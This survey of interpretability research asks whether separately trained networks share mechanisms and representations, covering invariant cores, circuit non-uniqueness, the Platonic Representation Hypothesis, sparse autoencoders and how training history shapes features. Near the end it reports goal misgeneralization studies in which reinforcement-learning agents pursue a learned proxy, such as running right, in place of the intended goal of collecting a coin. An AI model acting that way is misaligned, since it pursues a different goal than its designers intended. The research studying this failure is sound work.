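Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what separately trained networks have in common. Fruit sorter A, whose hidden activations for the lemon are 0.9 and 0.7, illustrates his method. If we replace both activations with their average, 0.8, the output is still 1.6. If we instead subtract the average from each, leaving 0.1 and −0.1, the output is zero, as it would be for any fruit. The average is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the output. The same is true of the unit in B that holds the sum, so A and B share a one-dimensional core.

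In larger networks, Schiffman searches for directions along which the activations vary a lot between inputs and to which the output is sensitive. These directions form a core, which he tests by ablation (removing part of the activations). The core is sufficient if the network still does the task with only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance without it.

His simplest experiment used random sequences of four symbols. Each symbol had a 75% chance of repeating and a 25% chance of being followed by the next one in a fixed cycle, so the best possible predictor is right 75% of the time. Three small transformers, trained from different starting weights, all reached 74.8%. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each had a three-dimensional core within its 64 hidden activations. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% when only the core was kept and fell to between 24% and 26% when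 it was removed. The cores pointed in very different directions, at angles of 76° to 89° to one another, but a linear map could convert one into another almost perfectly.

Some of that agreement would appear anyway, because linear maps are flexible. When Schiffman compared random three-dimensional slices of such networks, the two highest correlations were 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation was clearly different for the cores (0.95) and the random slices (0.16).

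More importantly, much of the result follows from the behaviour. As in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, networks that make the same predictions must have the same differences between the symbols' log probabilities, and four symbols have only three independent differences. Schiffman also found that a linear rule for how the core changes from one symbol to the next recovered the eigenvalues of the process that generated the sequences. But any code that put the four symbols at the corners of a tetrahedron would recover them too. This finding shows that the core records the current symbol, which the network needed to predict the next.

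The experiment on modular addition is more informative. Schiffman trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53. At first they memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 800 passes through the data, they suddenly began to answer new examples correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Compact cores appeared at the same time, and adding one to the answer corresponded to a set of rotations within the core. The method found these rotations without being set up to look for them. All three networks used rotations, but different ones, apparently corresponding to different circles among the 26 available.

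After the networks had mastered the task, continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the cores grow from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The penalty applies to squared weights, so spreading a job out reduces it. If one rotation of strength 1 can do the job, so can two of strength 0.5, with half the penalty (0.25 + 0.25 instead of 1). The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, while the number that had to be removed before the network failed rose steeply. Switching off the penalty kept the cores small. So even one network can give the same answers at two points in its training with quite different amounts of redundancy inside.

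### The same test on language models

Schiffman then studied six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Their behaviour is far from equivalent, but they can all do the tasks he chose. The first task was to make a verb agree with its subject after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the nearer noun is misleading. In each model he found a single direction that controls the choice between singular and plural. The scores below give the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance.

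| Change to the activations | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the direction | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the direction | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the direction | 0.02–0.09 |

For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction in one model cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of the prompts along this direction also correlated across models, at 0.62 to 0.94 between different families.

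The direction lies in roughly the last eighth of each model's layers, close to where the model has to choose a verb. A model that chooses correctly must have something there that separates singular from plural, so this finding is expected. The behaviour on these prompts didn't guarantee that the same direction would work elsewhere. Schiffman found it using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but reversing it while the models wrote freely also produced errors such as "artificial intelligence have". This suggests that the models reuse a representation of grammatical number across verbs.

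The second task takes more than one step. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", so it has to identify which name occurred twice. When Schiffman removed a core at the last word of the prompt, the models mostly still gave the right name, but reversing the same core made them give the wrong one. An intervention can therefore control a behaviour through a part that the network can work without. Also removing a second core, at the repeated name, brought the models close to chance. The two cores together had between 16 and 143 dimensions, at most 5% of a layer's size.

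He also fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last word. When he swapped the first core for one from a sentence with the names reversed, the model's own map predicted 77% of the change in the second core on average. A map from another model predicted 60% after he aligned the two models' activations, and nothing when he aligned them at random. This is the best evidence in the study for a shared mechanism, because the map describes a step between two places inside the models that the correct answer alone doesn't determine.

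### Many explanations of one network

All these comparisons assume that each network has a single mechanism to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence identify just one mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the question is which it does.

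They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task alone, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, about 0.5 when one is true and 1.1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as true, the unit computes "or", but if we count only values above 0.8, it computes "and". Either interpretation is allowed if it is consistent with the interpretations of the connected units. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

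Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for exclusive-or and looking for places in the network whose states responded to interventions as each procedure required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one.

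These totals partly reflect generous counting rules. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an unnecessary connection, and a circuit that works alone may not be what the whole network relies on. Stricter standards would eliminate many candidates, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But if two researchers study different networks and find circuits that don't match, they can't conclude that the networks work differently, since they might have found the same mismatch within one network.

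Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five real language models from the Pythia family. The models did a simple copying task in which they should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers searched automatically for the circuits involved, using common words, rare words and mixtures, three times for each condition, and got 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, as if the models had specialised. But connections found with one kind of word also helped the models copy the others, and swapping internal states between conditions didn't disrupt the copying. Repeated searches under the same condition also gave different circuits. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

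The researchers' tests could detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts, the tests showed that the circuits did different things. The results also depended on how finely the researchers defined a circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than just the selected connections, could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

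### When are two explanations equivalent?

Comparing whole families of networks is one way around this problem. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method works without knowing what the explanations are. They first alter the parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces many variants that should work in the same way. They then test whether one network's variants resemble one another more than they resemble the other network, measuring resemblance by how well a linear map converts between their activations. The score is 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if the two networks are always distinguishable.

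One experiment compared networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. It used six hand-written procedures, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time. Networks with the same procedure had high similarity scores. The four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, while sorting and counting procedures averaged 0.01 when compared with each other. So the score seems to detect a broad resemblance between methods as well as an exact match.

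The definition still requires someone to choose a level of description, which brings back the problem of grain. Any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent if an explanation treats the whole network as a single step, but a network is equivalent only to itself if the explanation specifies every weight. Sun and Toneva don't claim that the mathematics determines which level in between to use.

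The choice affects conclusions about real models. On the task with Mary and John, Sun and Toneva found average scores of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them, which suggests that the families use different mechanisms. Schiffman found that GPT-2 shares a mechanism for the same task with three other families. He didn't test Pythia, so the results don't strictly conflict, and they might not conflict even if he had. He compares only the few dimensions that control the answer, while Sun and Toneva compare much larger sets of activations, and two models could match on those few dimensions but differ in almost all their other activations.

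## Do large models come to represent the world in the same way?

No two large models behave identically. Two chatbots may get similar marks in the same exams, but they word their answers differently and make different mistakes. A language model and an image model don't even accept the same inputs. Comparisons of large models are therefore only indirect evidence about whether systems with identical behaviour share the same concepts. If models that behave differently had the same representations, we would expect models that behave identically to have them too. But if the representations differed, the difference in behaviour might be the reason.

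### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and models trained on either are supposed to recover the same description of the reality behind both.

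To test this, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in an image model, and the ten other captions whose activations in a language model were most similar to those of its own caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that match. For example, if two of the ten pictures nearest to a photo of a lemon have captions among the ten nearest to the lemon's caption, the lemon scores 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over all the pictures and kept the highest average from any pair of layers. For a given pair of layers, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), and two models with the same geometry would score 1.

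The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that between one and two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 image models with one another, and those that could do many tasks resembled each other more than those that could do few. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Jha and colleagues based on translating between different models' internal codes without learning from paired examples.

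### Why models might converge

One reason to expect large models to converge is that they have to do many tasks. Huh and colleagues credit this idea to Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle holds that harder goals have fewer solutions. For example, fruit sorter E uses only yellowness and fruit sorter F uses only length. If each also had to judge ripeness by colour and choose a box by length, both would need to encode both properties.

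This argument shows that the two networks need the same information, but they could still arrange it differently. Sorters A and B arrange it differently, and either could do all of these tasks with suitable output weights. The solutions in a small set can also be very different from each other.

Huh and colleagues also argue that if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it, whereas two small models may learn different approximations. They suggest another reason to expect convergence, which is that training favours simple solutions and this bias gets stronger as models grow. They need such a reason because, as they accept, networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Braun and colleagues' result for linear networks with the smallest possible weights fits the idea. The disorderly skull network fits it less well, since an orderly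 solution existed. But that network draws only one picture, and the hypothesis covers only systems that perform many tasks.

There is also a mathematical argument about what the shared representation would be. It concerns contrastive learning, in which a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. Under certain assumptions, the best possible model gives observations a and b the similarity

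K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose that 1% of scenes contain a lemon, 2% contain a teacup and 0.1% contain both. Chance alone would put them together in 0.02% of scenes, so the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. Then captions occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do, so a text model and an image model would arrive at the same similarities.

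Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions aren't like this. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". But they found that longer captions made the representations in language and image models more similar. They also worked out similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in small photographs. These resembled both the similarities in language models and those that people perceive.

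### Scores that rise by chance

Three studies in 2026 questioned what the scores measure, and a fourth questioned the other three. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher without being more alike. With thousands of units and only 1,024 inputs, some patterns in one model will match patterns in another by chance, which raises measures such as CKA. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 24 and 48 have 1,152, so the best pair is likely to score higher by chance.

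Their remedy is to find out what luck alone would produce. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recompute the score and repeat this, say, 200 times. The threshold τ is a value that the scores exceed only about 5% of the time when the two models are unrelated. If s is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. If s is the best score over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer at once and take the best score again, so that the threshold allows for the choice of layers too. An invented example shows how a trend can disappear.

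| Language model | Score | Threshold from shuffling | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Larger | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure that rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Overlap is less vulnerable to chance because unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours however many units they have.

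The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other. They named it after Aristotle because he wrote about relations between things. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would also agree on which items are neighbours. They found the same pattern in large enough video models.

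### What happens with more pictures

The neighbour overlap may overstate how alike the models are. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles, and two models can agree on these without having much else in common. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for a single neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. In a large collection, an image model may match a car to another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

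Two language models, or two image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the difficulty of telling close neighbours apart doesn't seem to explain the whole fall in the score for vision and language. That score stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the items. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories and differ on the details.

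Koepke and colleagues then checked whether the details were just noise, using photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Distances in two image models from different families correlated at about 0.82, and language models agreed closely with one another even on the order of items within a category. The correlation between image and language models was only 51–58% of the highest correlation between image models. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to 100–250 words. So each kind of model organises the details consistently, but in its own way. The researchers compare this to Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular species perceives it.

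The researchers also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. Newer models scored higher than older ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their representations matched those of image models less closely than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by how well a model predicts text. These results are evidence against the prediction that language models will keep becoming more similar to image models as they get stronger, though the researchers didn't test image models that had improved at the same pace.

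### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues compared two measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the results differ.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. Each tree joins 1,024 items with 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. This score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and all 204 pairs of models scored above chance after calibration.

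They then made both measures sensitive to distance. If two models share a neighbour or a link but give it lengths d₁ and d₂, measured relative to the other distances in each model, it counts only for

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where τ is now a tolerance and not the threshold used above. For lengths of 0.5 and 0.6, w is 0.83 when τ is 1, and 0.16 when τ is 0.1. The table shows how much of the original scores remained on average.

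| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any two models that aren't identical would lose points under this formula, so the fall itself is weak evidence. The flatter rise with model size at stricter tolerances, which appeared at both the local and global scales, is stronger evidence. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. The scales differed mainly at the strictest tolerance (0.0001), where 89.7% of the pairs still had significant local agreement and 40.2% had significant global agreement.

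### Putting the criteria in order

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies seem to conflict partly because they use tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Suppose one model puts a lemon and a lime 3 units apart, the lime and a tomato 4, and the lemon and the tomato 5. In another model, the same distances are 3, 4.5 and 7. The distances have the same order in both models, so the models have the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree, but they fail a test that requires equal distances. The main tests, from strongest to weakest, are as follows.

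| What must match | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | CKA, as Gröger and colleagues used it |
| The order of all distances | Links the tests above and below |
| Each item's nearest neighbours, or the spanning tree (neither implies the other) | Neighbours in Huh, Gröger and Koepke and colleagues, trees in You and colleagues |

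On this ordering, the Platonic hypothesis makes a claim at the top and rests on evidence from near the bottom.

Shi and colleagues also rechecked the other studies' results. Their main criticism of the calibration is that the pair of layers with the most chance similarity sets the threshold for the best pair. If that pair's chance similarity grows faster than the score, calibration can reverse a trend. They measured the trend as the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score.

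| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which is fair because the evidence in either direction is thin, with only three sizes of model in two of the families. Even the trend that survived calibration can also depend on how researchers process the activations. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before comparing models. Without that step, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

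The spanning trees add less evidence than they seem to, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they matched more in larger models. The evidence from You and colleagues is therefore stronger for global agreement than for global convergence.

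Shi and colleagues disagree less in their reply to Koepke and colleagues, but they attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together. In their own tests, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had also said that larger collections test finer distinctions. Both studies found that the overlap falls much less between models of the same kind, so the collapse still shows that vision and language models differ on the details.

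Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, two models can agree on the order of all distances while differing in the distances themselves. One contrastive learner stores the ratio in the lemon-and-teacup example and the other stores its log, which is larger whenever the ratio is larger. In simulations of this case, no pair of learners agreed on the complete order for eight test items after 268 million training examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion. Real vision and language models differ in the order itself, and so in which things they represent as more alike. Once the researchers had allowed for a difference in scale and a constant shift, letting one set of distances stretch in any order-preserving way explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch.

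### Do single features recur?

Researchers can look for individual features that appear in several models instead of comparing whole layers. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. People can often tell what a direction responds to, such as text about lemons.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary varies between training runs, so it isn't a fixed inventory of what a model contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of one language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. They found the same problem in other layers and in two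 other models, although an older type of sparse autoencoder was more consistent. If two dictionaries for one model differ this much, a mismatch between the dictionaries of two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

The features that recur seem to matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually. The 30% figure counts every feature equally, so it understates the agreement.

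Unstable features from different runs can still cover the same space. With fruit sorters A and B, for example, one dictionary might describe a fruit by yellowness and length, and another by their sum and difference. No single feature matches, but both pairs cover the same two-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs often recover the same space but divide it up differently, which fits with the shared low-dimensional cores that Schiffman found in six language models.

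Some evidence suggests that a single dictionary of features can describe several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes adapters that translate the activations of different language models into a shared space. A dictionary of 32,768 features, trained on activations from four models in that space, left 13–15% of their variation unexplained. For a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary, it left only 11% unexplained. This suggests that OLMo's activations have a similar structure, although the adapters may be partly responsible for the result. The dictionary could also describe each model with different entries, so a good reconstruction doesn't show how many features two models share.

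### Shared data as a rival explanation

Models might resemble one another because they learn from much the same data. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories. This could apply even to a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text, because people who post a photo of a lemon tend to post text about the lemon with it.

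Huh and colleagues cite some evidence that models don't need the same examples to develop similar representations. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained mostly on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the hybrid worked well. But people chose what to photograph in both sets. Training data also makes some difference. Image models trained on captioned pictures matched language models better than other image models did, and the match got worse after further training to classify images.

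Like the other explanation, the Platonic hypothesis holds that models converge because of statistical patterns in their data, but the two disagree about what the patterns reflect. Two models may both place lemons close to cocktails because people photograph and write about cocktails, not because of anything about lemons. Researchers could test this by training similar models on data from separate sources and varying how much the sources overlap. The comparisons of vision and language models described above used existing models, so they can't separate the effect of a shared world from that of a shared internet.

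The similarity may have other causes. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to make systems that think like people, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the similarity, because activations also depend on the input. That fits what Koepke and colleagues found when they changed the collection of pictures but kept the same models.

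### Agreement about what?

Suppose that the models agreed perfectly, and that neither chance nor shared data explained it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this still wouldn't show what the models represent. A state that responds to lemons also responds to the light that lemons reflect, and in a dim room it may respond to limes. A measure of similarity doesn't determine which of these the state is about. Two models that mistook the same limes for lemons would match just as well as two that never made a mistake. (Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the usual solutions appeal to a state's function.)

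Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. On the stronger reading, convergence shows that models are uncovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues encourage this reading when they compare their hypothesis to the view that successful sciences converge on the truth. On the weaker reading, models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, or a similar statistical model of whatever produces their data. The objection doesn't apply to the weaker reading, which isn't about what any particular state refers to. To support a stronger claim, Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the model uses a state and how the state contributes to success at particular tasks.

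They also present the calibration results as a practical example of their worry, but the two problems are separate. Shuffling the captions removes agreement due to chance, and doing so requires no theory of what representations are about. If some agreement remains, the question of what the representations are about is still as open as before.

Differences in how two models group things also don't settle whether they share concepts. An image model might group cars by the angle of the photograph and a language model by make, yet both could have states that refer to cars.

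## How does training history decide which properties a network encodes?

Two networks can learn from the same examples and still use different properties, because properties tend to occur together. Lemons are yellower and longer than limes, so a network can learn to tell the two apart by colour, length or both. Which it uses depends on its training history, meaning its data, rewards, starting weights and order of learning.

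### Two properties that always go together

Fruit sorters E and F, from the section on comparing representations, are extreme cases. E outputs twice a fruit's yellowness, F outputs twice its length, and both classify any fruit scoring above 1 as a lemon. Suppose yellowness and length are equal for every fruit in the training data.

| Fruit | Yellowness, length | Output of E | Output of F |
|---|---|---|---|
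| Lemon in training | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 (lemon) | 1.8 (lemon) |
| Lime in training | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 (lime) | 0.4 (lime) |
| Unripe lemon | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.6 (lime) | 1.6 (lemon) |
| Very ripe lime | 0.8, 0.3 | 1.6 (lemon) | 0.6 (lime) |

E and F agree on every training fruit and disagree only when colour and length conflict.

Training could produce either one. Suppose a network's output is a times the yellowness plus b times the length, and each correction changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. While the two inputs are equal, a and b change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. Training stops when they add up to 2.

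| a and b at the start | a and b at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Uses both equally, like sorter A |
| 1, −1 | 2, 0 | Uses only colour, like E |
| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | Uses only length, like F |

All three networks output zero for every training fruit at the start and give the right score at the end, so only their starting weights explain the difference.

Other parts of the history can have the same effect. If the camera measures length on a scale ten times smaller, and a and b both start at zero, the corrections to b are a tenth the size of those to a. Because b also multiplies an input a tenth the size, length supplies only about 1% of the final output. Length predicts the fruit as well as colour does, but the network learns it more slowly. The order of training also matters. If the network first trains with the length sensor switched off, a reaches 2 by itself. There are then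 no errors left to correct when the sensor comes on, so b stays at zero. The outcome also depends on how often the properties conflict. A few yellow limes in the training data would produce errors that gradually shift weight from colour to length.

### Easy properties crowd out harder ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how the ease of extracting a feature affects what image classifiers encode. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a linear probe could recover colour from the trained network almost perfectly, but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the probe recovered shape better than texture.

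Untrained networks had shown the same ranking (colour, then shape, then texture). A network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, and it preserves colour best. Training sometimes left less information about the second property than the random network had contained, even though that property predicted every label. In a separate experiment with lists of zeros and ones, a network could even encode an easy property in place of a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

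These results come from probes, so they don't establish which property the networks used. Three properties are also too few to show that how easily a property can be decoded before training causes its later ranking. But the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which properties networks use to classify images. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, named the shape only 22% of the time. Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%.

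The researchers then gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A network of the same design trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the design didn't force the network to use texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that texture was the right description. They point out that the elephant skin also covered the background, which gave texture an advantage, and that the "textures" contained colours and pieces of outline. The people in the experiment had also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time, either by smoothing away texture or by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces.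 A coarse grid disrupts the overall shape, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |

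The network with basic training depended most on local shape. The two studies measure different things, since a network can favour one property when two conflict and still manage without it. But both show that training makes a large difference. Among networks of the same design, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Part of the improvement in the last row may come from practice, because modern training often alters pictures in ways that resemble these tests.

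The order of the training pictures can matter as well as their content. Newborn babies' vision is blurred, faint and short of colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) filtered the training pictures to imitate this, then gradually removed the filter to follow the development of human vision up to age 25. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the strongest version of this training raised the share of choices based on shape from 34% to 90%. A milder version raised it to 70% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. When the researchers applied the same filters in random order, the network chose by shape less often, so the effect was not due only to the mixture of pictures.

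These scores come from the kind of test that Burgert and colleagues criticise. But the strongest version also did better on a different test, finding 36% of the abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, compared with 9% for a network with ordinary training.

### Coins, walls and colour channels

Agents that learn from rewards raise the same problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

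Even the two parts of this agent learnt different things from the same experience. The actor, which chooses the moves, learnt to move right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, learnt to respond to a location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in a replication. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a small difference that may just reflect skill at staying alive. More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

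Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learnt the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes to find out why. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid.

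Given a choice between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents went to the line and others went to the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the mazes they trained in. An agent that used the red grid would get no signal from a green line, so it would go to the gem. To check this, the researchers removed the background patterns and gave each agent a choice between a green line and a red one. The results of this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

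Many of these agents behaved on the training mazes in a way that fits the concept of a yellow line, but responding to brightness in one grid was enough to produce that behaviour. Neither "colour" nor "shape" quite describes what they used. Some differences between agents are also easy to miss. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

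### Two properties learnt equally well

In these cases, a network could succeed without using one of the properties. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studied networks that had to compute both. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a particular entry, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is harder because changing any one of the four changes the answer. The remaining 27 entries were noise, and the two correct answers were independent of each other. By the end of training, the networks gave both answers perfectly on new inputs.

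The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer depended on each answer. They used a linear regression to predict the activations from one answer at a time and calculated

R² = 1 − (variation left unexplained) / (total variation).

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learnt to give two answers, one easy and one hard. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variation in the network's internal representations, and the hard answer only about 5%. The easy answer's share kept growing long after the network had learnt it, especially while the network was improving fastest at the hard answer.

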